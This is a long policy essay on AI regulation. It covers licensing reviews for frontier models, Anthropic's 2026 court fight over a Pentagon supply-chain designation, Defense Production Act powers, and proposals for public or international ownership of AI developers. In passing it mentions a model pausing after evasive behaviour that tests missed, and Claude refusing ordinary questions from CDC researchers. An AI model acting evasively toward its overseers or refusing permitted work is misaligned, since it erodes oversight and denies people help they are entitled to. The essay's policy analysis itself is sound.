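A calculation like this shows that a review is easiest to justify for the few models that could plausibly cause enormous harm, and that officials can make the review less burdensome by running it alongside the developer's own tests. It won't settle whether to review a particular model, because nobody can tell a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance.

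Delay also harms people who would have used the model to protect themselves. If a hospital has to wait an extra month for a tool that finds security flaws, criminals have another month to exploit those flaws. A licence could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

Developers sometimes choose delays of this length. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. A company can choose the least damaging time for its own delay, but a delay imposed by a regulator may come at a worse time. If Tarn released a substantially changed version every 90 days, 60-day reviews would take up two-thirds of the time between versions.

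### Captured regulators and weak tests

A licence can protect established companies from competition. If tests and lawyers cost $20 million per model, an application would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company if it also spent less than $1 billion a year on research. That exemption seems fair as long as small companies' models are less dangerous, but it would be a serious gap if a small company found a cheap way to build a frontier model.

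Companies can also gain too much influence over the people who inspect them. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI auditors face similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

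A panel of experts that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has a good answer to this. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough, and consider assigning auditors to developers. An auditor that didn't depend on Tarn for its next contract would find it easier to fail Tarn's model.

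The objection that the tests aren't good enough is harder to answer. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. OpenAI's own tests missed the evasive behaviour that led it to pause a model. In the worked example, even a review that misses 60% of dangerous releases can be worthwhile, so a licence can be justified even if the tests are weak. But government review may make the developer less careful. Suppose Tarn's own tests would have caught half of its dangerous models. If Tarn stopped testing because the government now tests too, and the government's review caught only 40%, the public would be worse off. The law should therefore keep developers responsible for their own testing and shouldn't let them use a licence as a defence in court.

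### Political abuse

An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish a company or extract favours. The Common Dreams piece supports licensing but warns against this, citing unrestricted military access to AI models as one such favour. This concern is plausible. CAISSI, the renamed Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

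Congress could limit this danger by specifying in law what the reviewers may consider. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would confine its examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. A licence that depended on a model's opinions would probably violate the First Amendment anyway. De Mooy would add published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and accountability. Congress could also give the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, like the NRC's, but fixed terms offer only limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner years before the commissioner's term was due to end.

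Anthropic's proposal to leave the decision to a judge is probably the best protection against political abuse. But it would also make stopping a model harder when the evidence is incomplete, as it often will be.

Officials can already take a model off the market with an export control letter and no published threshold, so the danger of abuse exists even without a licence. A licence with written criteria, a deadline and a quick appeal could leave them with less discretion than they have now, but only if Congress also stopped agencies from using export controls as a second, unwritten licence.

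### Foreign competition

Opponents also argue that licensing would help China catch up. *After Mythos*, a national security plan from the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If every American release waited 30 days, American customers would get each model a month later, and their lead would shrink to six or seven months. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking with each new model, because developers could train the next one during the review.

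Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much more of the lead, because it would delay each successor. Over three generations of models, the waits could add up to six to nine months, about the whole lead. He would combine the wait with stronger controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of weights, so that Chinese developers would slow down too.

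The Common Dreams piece favours an agreement with China. It points out that a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and that training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, so inspectors would have sites to check. But after his September summit with President Xi, Trump rejected cooperation on AI apart from a channel for communicating about incidents. Until that changes, a short review is much easier to reconcile with competition than a long pause. A licence also wouldn't stop Americans from downloading a foreign model whose developer never applied for one.

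### What the new Congress could pass

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. The new Congress meets in January. Wiblin explains that a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. If every Democrat supports the bill, four Republicans would be enough. But overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

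Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

In September, Cruz and the Republican leader John Thune were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to sources, no other bill had a chance before 2027. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft, probably of the same bill, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The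 Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers might win enough votes in Congress to override a veto. He doubts that stronger rules have that much support yet, and expects that getting it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

Supporters can also attach AI rules to a bill that the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill or a government funding bill. Members of both parties are already trying to add tighter chip export controls to this year's defence bill, and Wiblin wants to use such bills to fund CAISSI properly. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. The review in the American AI Security Act could fit fairly naturally into a defence bill, since the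 NSA is part of the Defense Department. This might be the most realistic route to a federal licence in the next two years, but party leaders would probably drop the provision if the White House objected strongly enough.

Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, Cato Institute, 2026) argues that a federal law should replace the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. A company would find it very hard to get 50 separate licences for one model. But if Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal one, the public would have less protection.

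California's legislature, which returned on 7 December, can pass a law without the president's signature. Newsom's panel recommended requiring independent tests and letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. That is less than a licence, but most leading developers are based in California, and the state could have such a power before Congress agrees on anything similar.

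## Can a developer refuse to let a government use its model?

Governments buy AI models as well as regulate them, and an army may want to use a model in ways its developer's terms forbid. An American developer can normally refuse to supply such a customer. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was mostly about what the government is allowed to do to a company that refuses.

### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

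American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and kill targets without a human deciding.

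In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, an objection that a better model could remove. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law wasn't written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for 50 million phones. At ten minutes per phone, about 4,200 analysts would need a year to work out where each owner sleeps, worships and protests, so nobody does it. An AI system might do it in days without any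 change in the law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the Pentagon without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that private companies don't make military decisions and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

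On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

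### What a designation adds to a refusal to buy

A designation goes further than a customer's decision to stop buying, because it can also restrict what other companies use when they work for that customer. Suppose a firm called Dunmore sells the army software for scheduling truck repairs, and uses Claude both in that software and in its own payroll department. If the army stopped buying Claude for itself, Dunmore could carry on as before. Under a designation, officials can make Dunmore remove Claude from the army's software. Hegseth's announcement would have made Dunmore drop Claude from payroll too, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

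The Pentagon made its designation under two laws. A 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar acts by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| Government action | Who has to stop using Claude | Status in December 2026 |
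|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own contracts | The Pentagon | Lawful if it follows normal procurement rules |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers of national security systems, for that work | Unlawful, under an August ruling |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Pentagon contractors, for covered work, once a contracting officer tells them in writing | In force |
| Hegseth's announcement | All military contractors, for any purpose | Unlawful, under the August ruling |
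| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Unlawful retaliation, under the August ruling |

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Losing only the $200 million agreement would have cost it far less. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

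### Two courts, one set of facts

Anthropic challenged the two designations under separate statutes, so it sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms.

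Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't see the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government then conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because Hegseth had just threatened to declare the company essential to national security.

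The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the 2018 law and in April refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority required only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail the military when lives depended on it, not a bad motive. According to Mondaq, the majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, and that the lack of advance notice did not change the result. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also requires malice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called Hegseth's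 decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The incidents behind the majority's concern look minor. Claude had refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

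The majority had a better argument about training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. A contract can't remove a tendency to refuse that was trained into the model, and tests won't find every case. But this is true of every developer's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. If the difference is Anthropic's terms, any supplier that insists on a condition the Pentagon dislikes could count as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

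Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the designation under the 2018 law as binding until it does.

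Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November television interview in which Michael said that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two uses in dispute in Lin's account of the negotiations, in which Michael had taken part. Either he had different terms in mind or he overstated the restrictions.

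### What could the Defense Production Act compel?

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

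The government could make three demands of Tarn, the imaginary developer. It could demand the service Tarn already sells, on Tarn's usual terms, ahead of other customers. The act clearly covers this first demand. It could demand the same model without the bans on certain uses. Or it could order Tarn to retrain the model so that it stops refusing military tasks.

Lawyers disagree mainly about the second demand. On the narrow view, the act only gives the government's orders priority over other customers' orders. The rules for priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a ban on autonomous killing could be one of those terms. On the broad view, the act covers any order the president considers necessary for national defence and any company able to fill it. Lawyers who take this view argue that Tarn would supply the same weights with or without the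 bans, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to defeat a wartime order by writing its own conditions.

In 2020 the government used the act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which normally makes cars. This order gives the broad view some support, but General Motors had already begun preparing to make ventilators, so the case is weak evidence of what the government can make an unwilling company do.

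The third demand is the hardest to justify, because Tarn's researchers would have to create a model that Tarn doesn't sell. Tarn could also object on free speech grounds if the retraining changed what the model says. Officials couldn't use the act to seize the weights, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

An order of the second kind would have changed less at the Pentagon than Hegseth's threat implied. His department already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not monitor or switch off, so only the contract prevented the two banned uses. The order would have removed that legal restriction and, more importantly, secured access to future models.

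### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI works with the Pentagon and says it has similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement by OpenAI that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions".

This makes it puzzling that the Pentagon punished Anthropic. OpenAI's bans may permit more than they seem to. If a contract defines mass surveillance as illegal surveillance, banning it restricts the Pentagon no more than "any lawful use" does. Amodei apparently suspected something similar. In a leaked internal memo, he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor hours after losing his own contract. Or Lin may have been right that the Pentagon objected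 less to the limits than to Anthropic's public defence of them.

The evidence on Google and xAI is indirect. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, and he told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers hadn't raised Anthropic's concerns. If Google's and xAI's contracts follow the memo, they set no limits beyond the law.

| Limit | Kind | What it can do |
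|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two bans | Contractual | Give Anthropic a legal complaint, if it ever learns of a breach |
| Claude's trained-in refusals | Technical | Stop some tasks, though not predictably |
| Claude Gov's monitor | Technical | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see; it blocks nothing |
| OpenAI's three bans | Contractual, according to OpenAI | Depends on the wording and on who interprets it |
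| OpenAI's support for new laws on military AI | Stated policy | Binds nobody |
| Google's and xAI's terms | Probably none beyond the law | Leave the limits to Congress, the courts and the Pentagon |

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth holds that an elected government's armed forces shouldn't be bound by a supplier's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. That would be a serious problem if a missile were minutes away. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Voters can also remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's directors.

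This position works well against some reckless companies. If Tarn's chief executive banned the military from using its model against a country where he had investments, the Pentagon would be right to reject the term. The position gives less protection against a company that sells an unreliable model for choosing targets because the contract pays well, since only the Pentagon's own testing would stop that.

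Limiting a government to lawful uses of a model offers little protection if that government is abusive, because officials strongly influence what counts as lawful. For example, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress.

Anthropic holds that a company may choose what it sells. Refusing keeps the company and its staff from taking part in something they think is wrong, and a public refusal can alert voters to what the government wants. But refusing does much less to protect the public. If four developers could each supply a surveillance system, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing, there is still a 59% chance that at least one agrees. If the threat of a designation cuts each developer's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that at least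 one agrees rises to 94%. A right to refuse also does not protect the public from a reckless company, which may never use it.

A third position is that Congress should set the limits, so that neither side decides alone. OpenAI's stated view is close to this. It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". A law could ban mass surveillance whichever company supplied the model, and require reliability tests that a careless developer couldn't skip. But Congress is slow, the president can veto its bills, and a legislature loyal to an abusive president might make the abuse legal. Secret military uses are also hard to police, so the law would need records that the Pentagon couldn't edit and inspectors with security clearances.

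Congress seems best placed to set permanent limits, and it could do so while leaving Anthropic free to decline a contract and the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The designation undermines that arrangement by making refusal very costly, so Congress could reserve it for sabotage and for products that fail specific tests.

A government will find it harder to buy from another developer when one developer's model is much better than the rest. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A government in that position may conclude that it needs its own model.

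## Should governments or the public own the most powerful systems?

A government that wants its own model could buy into a developer, take one over or build one from scratch. In 2026 politicians on the left and the right called for some kind of public ownership, with the aims of sharing AI's profits with the public and letting officials stop a dangerous release. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, rightly considers these aims separately, since a state can own shares worth billions and have no power to delay a release, or own almost nothing and have a veto.

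| Arrangement | Who could halt a release | Who would profit from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | The developer's directors, as now | Investors, including the state in proportion to its stake |
| Golden share | The state, if releases are among the decisions it can veto | The existing investors |
| Half of the voting shares | The state's directors, if a release needs the board's approval | The state and the other investors, equally |
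| Publicly run developer | The head of the agency and the officials above | The treasury, or users if the agency charges only its costs |
| International project | Member states by vote, and in practice the host country | Members, usually in proportion to what they pay in |

### Shares without votes

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said of the AI companies that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner. Officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July the Financial Times reported a more specific version, in which OpenAI suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Anthropic was reportedly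 not involved in the talks (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in both companies, he said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, each person would get about $6 a year from the OpenAI stake, plus whatever came from the other developers.

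The stake might give the government no power over safety. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors regardless of who owns the other shares, so the government couldn't elect any directors with 5% of the ordinary votes. If it disliked a release, it could sell its shares or use the powers it already has as a regulator. The stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, but a higher valuation wouldn't give the government more control.

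Trump's model for these deals is Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker for about $8.9 billion. According to Intel, the government got no seat on the board and no right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. A shareholder in Anthropic on the same terms would have no right to see the company's safety tests.

As an investment, though, the Intel stake has done very well. It was worth about $50 billion by June 2026, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. But such gains aren't guaranteed. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) notes that the government lost roughly $10 billion on its rescue of the carmaker General Motors.

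### A golden share

A golden share lets the state veto certain decisions even if it has no claim on the profits. The Trump administration obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the share lets the government appoint one independent director and block specific decisions, such as cuts to promised investment. Paoli (2025) reports that within months Trump used it to stop U.S. Steel from shutting down a plant in Granite City, Illinois.

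A golden share in Tarn would let the government block a dangerous release only if releases were among the decisions the share covered. If officials copied the U.S. Steel list, the president could stop Tarn from moving its headquarters to Toronto but not from publishing the weights of a model that can attack power grids. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for a veto that applies when public safety is threatened. That would address safety more directly, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a threat.

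It also matters who holds the share. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump writes, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that these powers won't pass to later presidents in the same form. A veto over AI releases would be needed for much longer than one presidency, so it should probably belong to an office with published criteria.

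European governments have less freedom to use golden shares. In 2010 the EU's highest court struck down Portugal's special rights in its main telephone company because they discouraged investors from other member states. A French golden share in the developer Mistral would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered only narrow questions of public security.

### Half of every large company

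Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more. On 18 June 2026, his office announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it covers companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

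A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provides, and one member would have to bring expertise in AI safety. The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals can conflict, and the summary doesn't say which comes first. For example, holding back a profitable model might protect the public but weaken the company's finances.

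Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that, or $350 billion, each year would give each American just over $1,000. Half of OpenAI plus half of Anthropic would be worth only about $1 trillion at the valuations mentioned so far, so most of the fund would have to be shares in other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

The state would also get as many board seats as the other owners, Fortune (2026) reports. With half the votes, its directors could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but they couldn't pass one alone. Whether they could block a new model would therefore depend on the company's release rules. Suppose the state's directors at Tarn oppose a release and the other half of the board supports it. If the board must approve each release, the model stays in-house. But if the chief executive can release models unless the board objects,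 the tied vote wouldn't stop the release, even though the public owns half the company.

The dividend could also weaken the state's control. Fast-growing developers seldom pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its annual payments. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would fall below half in the first year and to about 30% after ten years. Congress could prevent this by limiting payments to what the fund receives, but most Americans would then get far less than $1,000 at first.

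According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January, and Trump could veto any new version the next Congress passes. Trump said in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the bill.

### A publicly run developer

Some people want the state to run the developers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into government agencies if investors decide they can't earn a growing return. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI, since companies trained it on humanity's collective work, so any bailout should mean public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the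 AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted to own.

The president couldn't take over AI companies by order alone. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that Trump has avoided lawsuits over government stakes by getting each company's consent, and that a federal agency can acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. The government would also have to pay the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $2 trillion at recent valuations, which is why some supporters of public ownership would wait for a crash.

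There is a good case for public control. Voters can remove a government but not Altman, Amodei or Zuckerberg, and in most of these companies even the shareholders can't remove them. Legislators and courts can also demand a government's records.

A public agency also has no profit to protect. An agency that gave full weight to its citizens' losses would have held back the model in the earlier worked example, which brought its developer $3 billion but imposed $5 billion of expected harm on society. But officials don't bear those losses personally either, and a government may take large risks for military advantage.

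Security would probably improve too. A state can vet staff, use classified warnings about foreign spies and put armed guards around a data centre, and it would have one set of weights to protect instead of several. But secrecy has failed before, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime programme to build the bomb.

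Finally, nationalisation would end the race between American developers. The model by Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the benefit. If four American developers and one Chinese developer are moderately hostile to each other (an enmity of 0.5), and each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 44%. If the four Americans merge and the two remaining teams are completely hostile (an enmity of 1), the chance falls to 33%. If every team knows all the others' capabilities, perhaps through spying, the merger reduces the risk only from 45% to 42%. These figures leave out the longer lead that a merged American project might have, but the benefit is still much smaller than one would expect from removing three of the five teams.

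### The case against

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and government stakes in AI companies. He argues that people find out which ideas work when many firms can try things and fail in a market, whereas a government that owns AI companies has to choose firms and technologies itself. He says America would then lose the private investment and openness that put it ahead of other countries.

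Thierer also expects companies to spend their effort pleasing officials. He quotes the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned firms suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference". His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers.

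This evidence is good on prices and innovation, but less useful on catastrophic risk. Trial and error works well for finding a cheaper flight or a better chatbot because people survive the errors. Thierer's objection to picking technologies also applies much less to a non-voting 5% stake. He would answer that small stakes lead to larger demands, and the case of the Granite City plant gives that argument some support. Trump used a share he had obtained on national security grounds to keep the plant open, although the R Street Institute calls it unprofitable.

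Thierer's warning about speech is harder to answer. If officials owned a chatbot that millions of people use for news, they could influence what it says about them. The First Amendment would offer little protection, because it mainly limits what the government does to other people's speech and lets the government choose its own. A public developer would need legal guarantees of editorial independence, like a public broadcaster, and a determined president might still override them. Thierer would rather use broad taxes to share the wealth and general regulation to reduce the risks.

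### One Western project or several?

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers merging all Western development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It finds that a single project would reduce racing within the West and give thieves fewer targets. The effect on China is uncertain, because a longer American lead might let both sides relax or might frighten China into speeding up.

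Each additional developer adds another chance for something to go badly wrong. If four developers each had an independent 3% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one did would be about 11%, so a single project would be safer if its risk stayed below that. Real developers use similar methods, however, so their risks aren't independent. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will find a better safety technique or publish convincing evidence of danger, which the others can then use.

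Hadshar and Davidson call the overall answer very unclear, but they tentatively guess that a single state project would be bad because it would concentrate power. The same government would develop the best model, use it in its army and judge whether it was safe. Today an engineer who rejects an order can move to a competitor, a court can buy a model from another supplier, and Anthropic can refuse a contract. Under a single project, those options would disappear, and a leader who wanted to seize power would face no domestic rival with a comparable system.

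I find this convincing, although a handful of companies is not a strong check either. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave way to officials in June, and several companies provide less protection than their number suggests if they all give in to the same officials.

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. The research group Convergence Analysis calls such a process soft nationalisation, and expects the US government to add one measure after another as its security concerns grow and to take over a developer completely only as a last resort.

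This gradual path seems the most likely, because officials mainly want control over hacking, weapons and exports to China, and they can get most of that without owning anything. American Action Forum, a think tank, counts more than a dozen companies in which the administration has taken direct stakes. One disadvantage of a gradual process is that Congress, which would have to debate and vote on a takeover, may never vote on twenty smaller measures that together have much the same effect.

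### International projects

Governments could also build AGI together. People often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and each member state has one vote on its council. The council controls CERN's accelerators, staff and budget, but other countries could and did build their own accelerators, so it has never controlled particle physics as a whole.

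CERN's treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. This openness works because nobody can rebuild a 27-kilometre accelerator from a published paper. An AI laboratory that published its model's weights would give everyone the model itself, and one that kept them secret would no longer be much like CERN. CERN is therefore a better template for research on safety methods than for a frontier developer.

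William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a different precedent in a March 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation. Intelsat, which began in 1964, owned and ran the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its members owned the ground stations and paid to use the satellites. Each member's votes and share of the profits depended on how much it had invested. The American member, a private company called Comsat, started with about 61% of the votes. No decision could pass without Comsat, but on important questions it also needed partners with at least another 12.5%. Later rules capped any one member's votes at 40%.

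Under this arrangement, the United States could at first block any release and would take the largest share of the profits. Its allies would get access to the system, some of the profits and a limited say. That might persuade them not to build their own, and the United States would be much more likely to accept these terms than a system of one vote per country.

An AGI project would differ from Intelsat in several ways that weaken the comparison. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started a rival system in 1971, which did little harm, but a rival AGI project in China would continue the race that worries people most. No Intelsat member could easily seize a satellite in orbit, but if the AGI project's data centre were in Texas, the US government could take it over regardless of the project's voting rules. Members could make this harder by dividing the computing among several countries.

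The stakes could also be far higher. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses the possibility that AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Voting rules written for a telephone network would then determine who governs everyone, including countries that never joined.

### Can a state regulate what it owns?

A government that profits from releases has a reason to allow them. The federal government already has some of this incentive, because it taxes company profits at 21%. If it also owned 5% of Tarn, its share of each extra dollar of taxable profit would rise from 21 cents to about 25. If it owned half, it would get about 60 cents. So OpenAI's proposal would increase this incentive only slightly, while Sanders's would increase it a great deal.

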